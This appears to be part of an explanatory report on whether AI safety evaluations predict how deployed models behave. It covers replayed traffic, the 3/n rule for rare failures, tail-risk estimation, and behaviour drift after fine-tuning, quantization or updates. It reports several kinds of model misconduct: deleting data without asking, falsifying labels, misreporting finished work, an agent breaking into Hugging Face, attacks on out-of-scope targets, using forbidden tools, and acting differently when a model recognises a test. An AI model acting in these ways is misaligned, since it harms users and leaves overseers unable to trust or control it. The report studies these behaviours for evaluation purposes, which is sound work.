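OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-6 Astra, replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks. It reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Newer models may therefore recognise replayed tasks as tests more often than GPT-5.2 recognised replayed chats. In tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at the main level of serious misbehaviour, though either model could have recognised the test without writing it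 down.

### Checking from outside

All of these forecasts come from a developer studying its own models with its own graders. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's errors. A grader that misses half of all lies will do so both times, so the forecast could look accurate even though the predicted and observed rates were both half what they should be.

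Outside researchers generally can't repeat the comparison, because users' conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who also worked on the original study, tested a public substitute called WildChat. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer models and compared the results with private traffic.

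Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat, a set of old public chats, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time. An outsider could therefore learn something useful from old public chats, but would often choose the model that misbehaves more.

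WildChat was much less useful for predicting behaviour connected with agents' work. For six such behaviours, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours. An email agent that misreports refunds would fall into this group.

Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models by four developers. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages long conversations to look for serious misconduct, the two rankings correlated at 0.97. Everyday conduct may predict conduct when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as giving in too easily to users. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and agreement between two tests doesn't show that either predicts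 behaviour in use.

Tests can also make models look worse than they are in use, as Hsu and Arnesen found with respect for warnings.

### Behaviour too rare for the test

A simulation can only count behaviour that turns up in its sample. If a behaviour has the same probability p in each of n independent replies, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of this, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms:

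n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,000 messages, this gives the earlier limit of 0.3%. The last column of the table applies this limit to the email company, whose agent writes 500 messages a day, or 182,500 a year.

| Test replies, all without a failure | Highest plausible rate per 100,000 | Failures this would allow in a year |
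|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 548 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 55 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 5 or 6 |

To show that its agent probably fails less than once a year, the company would need about 550,000 test replies without a failure.

GPT-5.4's calculator hacking occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies. A test of 1,000 prompts from the same traffic would show no cases about 70% of the time, since (1 − 0.000352)^1000 is about 0.70. Testers would need about 8,500 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the email agent misbehaved at the same rate, the company could expect about 64 cases a year.

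OpenAI describes a test by Apollo Research in which GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels. When the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause, Astra produced none in 20,000 runs, which puts the rate with that prompt below about 0.015%. Apollo still considers the low rates weak evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often mentioned being tested.

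The 3/n rule also assumes independent trials, and a thousand rewordings of ten situations are not independent. Even a simulation of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Forecasting from near misses

Testers can learn more from each query by estimating how likely it is to cause a failure, instead of recording only whether it did. A model that refuses a harmful request once may still comply one time in 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They measured it for a small set of queries, then used the results to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

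Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one query in n. Jones and colleagues assumed that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. This pattern follows from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, together with an assumption about the shape of the distribution. They fitted the pattern to the ten highest values in the test and extended it to larger n.

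In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The values of −log Q are 9.21 and 6.91, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log Q by 0.75. Continuing the pattern gives 5.18 for one query in 10,000 and 3.89 for one in 100,000, or probabilities of 0.56% and 2.0%. Testers should therefore expect about one query in 100,000 to have at least a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, though few if any queries in a test of 1,000 would come near that level.

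Jones and colleagues tested whether a small set of queries could be used to forecast risk across a much larger set. They used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly with Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries.

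A factor of ten is still a wide margin, and most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, not the probability of any harmful answer. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones. That assumption would fail if customers learned which complaints get refunds and changed what they wrote.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method for estimating how often a single query produces a harmful answer. The method steers the model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples answers from it, and corrects for the change by counting each harmful answer as P(o)/U(o) instead of 1. Here P(o) is the probability that the original model gives answer o, and U(o) is the probability that the unsafe version does. If the unsafe version gives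 harmful answers 20% of the time, and these count for 1/2,000 each on average, the original model's rate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues say they can estimate rates of this size from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, testers would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the chance of a rare event by breaking it into more common stages. For example, if 10% of prompts produce replies of over 1,000 tokens, 10% of those produce over 2,000, and 10% of those produce over 4,000, the chance of a reply over 4,000 tokens is 0.1³, or 0.1%. At each stage, the method tries prompts close to those that have already produced long replies. It can estimate the chance of extremely long replies from as few as 200 runs, without access to the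 model's internals.

However, the prompts are strings of tokens that the program generates from random numbers. When Eshra and colleagues generated them differently, the estimates changed substantially. The researchers say the probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in use. The email company would still need a realistic sample of its own messages.

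### What earlier tests had foreseen

Some of the most serious failures of 2026 happened in situations unlike any in these chat samples. According to METR, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Agents had shown a similar tendency in earlier tests such as PropensityBench, where they often used a forbidden tool when the permitted one kept failing, though those scores didn't measure how often agents would break rules in other work.

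OpenAI later drew on the incident to build a test of whether an agent goes beyond its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when run without the safeguards used in its public release. Evaluators would almost certainly notice a tendency that strong within ten runs, but only if they had thought to test the right situation, which is much easier after an incident.

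GPT-6 Astra went beyond its target in 0% of cases in the same test. The UK AI Security Institute then gave it simulated cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get malicious code into other people's software. It made such attacks in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet.

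Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, so it might behave differently in a real one. Still, it got a perfect result in one test but not in a closely related situation. If the email agent invents a refund and the company adds that case to its tests, passing that case later would be weak evidence that the agent won't invent a delivery date.

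## How long does a result hold once the model or its use changes?

If the email company kept the same model, instructions and tools, and its customers kept sending the same kinds of messages, the results of a March test would still apply to the agent in December. But developers and customers keep changing parts of an agent, often without a change to the product's name.

| What changes | Who usually changes it | Example |
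|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Developer | An update behind the same model name |
| Fine-tuning | Customer | Further training on the company's past emails |
| Compression | Whoever runs the model | Storing each parameter with fewer digits to save money |
| System prompt | Developer or customer | A new sales target |
| Reasoning setting | Customer | Less reasoning before each reply |
| Safeguards | Developer | A looser filter on harmful output |
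| Tools | Customer | A web browser |
| Memory | The agent | Stored notes about earlier complaints |

### Updates behind the same name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, roughly the level of guessing. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task, and GPT-4 improved on questions that require linking several pieces of knowledge. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions in June than in March.

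Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 had become worse at following users' instructions, which they believe contributed to many of the changes. A model that doesn't follow an instruction about how to work through a problem may fail even if it could still solve it, so the fall in performance doesn't show that GPT-4 had lost an ability.

Newer models have changed in similar ways. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. Kaplan objects that such studies don't report the smallest change they could have detected, so readers can't tell how large a change a finding of "no change" rules out.

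Many developers let customers choose a dated version of a model, with parameters that stay fixed until the developer withdraws that version. The safeguards around the model can still change.

### What fine-tuning changes

Qi and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training even when the data were harmless and commonly used, though harmful data weakened it more.

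Kaplan measured the effect in two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each fine-tune used 6,000 medical questions, and the fine-tunes differed only in their share of subtly harmful answers. Kaplan then tested the models on other subjects. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, offered the model more resources, access or autonomy than its task needed. Another language model classified the replies, and only replies that declined the offer counted as aligned.

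Qwen can reason before it answers or reply directly. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers compared with a model fine-tuned only on correct advice. Kaplan did not train Llama on the two lowest shares.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
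| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers looked no worse than the one trained on correct advice. Turning reasoning off, without changing the parameters, made it give aligned answers 30 percentage points less often. The harmful share of its medical advice rose from 2% to 42%. Its internal activations had shifted steadily as the share of harmful training answers grew, so the training had changed the model even where its answers looked normal.

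It is unclear why reasoning hides the change. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of it, and replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler text seemed to hide about half as much, so the content of the reasoning can't be the whole explanation. A company that reduces reasoning to save money could bring out behaviour that did not appear in its tests.

Kaplan sampled every version twice to separate such changes from noise, and the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. At the usual 5% significance level, the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. Here that was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. The fall of 4.7 points at a 25% harmful share could therefore be noise.

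Few companies would train an agent on harmful medical advice, so the fine-tune on correct advice is closer to ordinary use. It left Qwen's answers about resources almost unchanged, at 96.6% aligned compared with 95.6% before. The share of harmful requests that Qwen refused fell from 87.1% to 78.6%. This drop agrees with what Qi and colleagues found, but the test used only 35 requests and could not reliably detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 points.

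Kaplan also cites studies that give more reason for caution. Nghiem and colleagues found that long fine-tuning on harmless instructions made models less resistant to sycophancy. Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found that misaligned answers were twice as common when the prompt asked for a structured data format. Agents use such formats to call tools, so a fine-tuned email agent might behave worse in its tool calls than in the emails it writes.

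### Compression, memory and safeguards

Compression usually lowers benchmark scores only slightly, but it can undo changes that developers made for safety. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) on models trained to forget certain material. When the training method was designed to preserve general usefulness, the models retained on average 21% of that material at full precision and 83% after compression to four bits per parameter.

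Rounding explains this. If the forgetting changes a parameter from 0.52 to 0.54 and compression then rounds it to one decimal place, the result is 0.5, the same as if the parameter had never changed. A test of the full-precision model is therefore weak evidence that a compressed copy lacks the same knowledge.

Memory changes a model's input but not its parameters. In one of Kaplan's experiments, the conversation began with 100 medical exchanges, written as if Qwen had given the answers. With reasoning on, Qwen's later answers about resources were the same or nearly the same whether the medical answers were harmful or correct. This is mildly reassuring about agents that have bad advice in their notes. But the medical exchanges and the test questions were about different subjects, and a record of past lies to customers might have more effect on an agent's next email to a customer.

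A change in safeguards can alter a result even if the model stays the same. If a company tested a model and its output filter together in March, then loosened the filter in June, the filter would let through replies that the March result didn't include.

### Training that makes good behaviour last

Developers may be able to make good behaviour harder to disrupt. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this on models that had received the beneficial-trait training described earlier. Before each conversation, they added text that steered the model towards inaccurate and overconfident medical guidance. On five health and mental-health evaluations, the beneficial-trait model's average score fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while an equally trained comparison model's fell from 0.395 to 0.144.

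A prompt that encouraged careful guidance raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the training had not made the model generally unresponsive to instructions. A single harmful prompt still lowered the trained model's score by about a quarter.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Beneficial-trait model |
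|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the beneficial-trait model's other behaviour worsened much less. The comparison doesn't show that the beneficial traits caused the difference, because the other model had not gone through reinforcement learning, and any long training of that kind might have had the same effect. Jagadeesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and recommend tests with other models and other harmful data.

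### When European rules accept an earlier assessment

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary 2025 code of practice, sets out one way to meet them. A provider that follows it must carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a model and list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for calling the risks acceptable would no longer hold.

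The provider has to repeat the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. Examples include further training, access to additional tools, more computing power for each answer, new kinds of use and serious incidents. If the provider caused the change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. It can keep any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

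The evidence supports this list well, since training, tools and reasoning settings have all changed behaviour in experiments. The weak point is that a provider must first have grounds to believe that something has changed. A provider that tested Kaplan's 75% fine-tune only with reasoning on would have found no such grounds. The example about computing power also covers only an increase, whereas the change in Kaplan's model appeared when reasoning was off. The code also calls for simpler tests throughout a model's life, at points the provider chooses, such as after a set time or amount of training. These would help if they covered the settings that customers use.

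For its most capable models, a provider also has to update its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and access to tools haven't changed, or if a more capable model will follow in less than a month. A fixed interval makes sense as a backstop, but six months would be too long as the only rule, because ChatGPT's behaviour changed substantially within two or three months in the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Kirgis and colleagues.

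A provider can also rely on another model's assessment. The new model has to meet three conditions to count as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a given risk:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on short benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
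- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

If the model meets these conditions, the provider doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, illustrates this with a developer that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together, shows that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards.

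This reasoning is sound for risks that depend on ability. If Opus can't help someone build a weapon, even with good elicitation, a less capable model from the same family probably can't either. The reasoning is much weaker for risks such as deception or resistance to shutdown, because models with similar capability scores can behave very differently. The third condition is meant to cover such differences, but a provider may not know of any because nobody has looked for them. The reference model may not have had a full assessment either. A model already on the market when the Commission published the chapter can qualify without one if its provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

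### What triggers a new evaluation at the developers

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, the company publishes a report on catastrophic risks every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released models and some internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Similar models can share an analysis if Anthropic justifies grouping them.

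For public releases, this timetable depends on the assumption that a model which is not much more capable is unlikely to be much more dangerous. That assumption is reasonable for help with weapons, but the evidence is against it for propensities. In peralice's small experiment, for example, a notice about being tested greatly reduced cheating in Claude Fable 5.2 but barely changed it in Fable 5.1. However, the policy concerns the published analysis of catastrophic risks. Anthropic also publishes a system card, a separate report with test results, when it releases a new model.

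According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company evaluates a model and its safeguards during research, before its own staff use the model for practical work, and before outside release. The model has to pass a safety review to reach the next stage, so OpenAI doesn't treat a good result in one setting as enough for a setting with more access. This fits the evidence. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on one test of staying within its target but not on a similar one.

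A review between stages can't catch a change that happens within a stage, such as a new system prompt after release. OpenAI therefore also monitors its leading models in most internal and external settings. In August 2026, OpenAI was also changing its rules by rewriting its main safety document, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

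The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024 and since revised, aimed for new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective computing power (adjusted for better training methods) and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Such intervals work if capabilities grow gradually enough for testers to notice a dangerous one in time. They would not protect against changes in propensity, since training on 6,000 examples, which takes a tiny amount of computing power by comparison, was enough to change the behaviour of both of Kaplan's models.

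### From March to June

Suppose the email company tests its agent in March. By June, it has told the agent to offer a discount before any refund, given it a browser to check delivery firms' websites, and fine-tuned it on 6,000 past emails. The results in the table are invented.

| March result | In June |
|---|---|
| Finds the right order in 96% of cases | Probably still close, but worth a quick check |
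| Makes a false statement in 2% of replies | Unknown |
| Lies less often than a rival model | Unknown |
| Ignores 99% of malicious instructions hidden in emails | Uncertain for emails, unknown for web pages |
| Can't find a customer's new address if the records lack it | No longer reliable |

The first result is about a capability, and after the changes the agent still has the information and tools it used to find orders. Fine-tuning could have damaged the skill, though, or the agent could now open the browser when it should search the records. Rerunning a hundred of the March tasks would show whether performance had dropped by a large amount.

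The rate of false statements could have changed for three reasons. The discount rule gives the agent an incentive to make refunds sound harder to get. The browser gives the agent new facts to misreport, but also lets it check where a parcel is instead of guessing. The past emails may include replies in which staff misled customers, and the agent may have learned to do the same. The comparison with the rival no longer holds either, because the rival received none of these changes.

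In March, the agent read only emails and order records. Websites are a new source of malicious instructions, which the email tests don't cover no matter how many the agent passed. Its failure to find an address no longer predicts what it will do, because it now has a tool it lacked then. Its successes at finding orders are more likely to still hold, since a new tool rarely removes an ability.

The company can test the June agent on the March messages, with the reasoning setting it plans to use for customers. With 1,000 messages in each test, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false statements from 2% to 4%. The March set can't contain messages that require the browser, so the company also needs new ones that do.

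If the rate has risen, the company can look for the cause by undoing one change at a time, which takes three more runs. This may not be enough if the changes interact. The discount rule might cause harm only when the agent has also learned from old emails to write that a parcel "is on its way" without checking. Testing each change alone would then miss the problem, and testing every combination of the three would take eight (2³) versions of the agent.

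None of the rules above would require the company to do this. The experts who drafted the European Commission's chapter expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 providers, and the large-scale risks it covers do not include false statements about parcels. The company would need its own rule, such as having the agent answer the March messages again before any new instruction, tool or fine-tune goes live.
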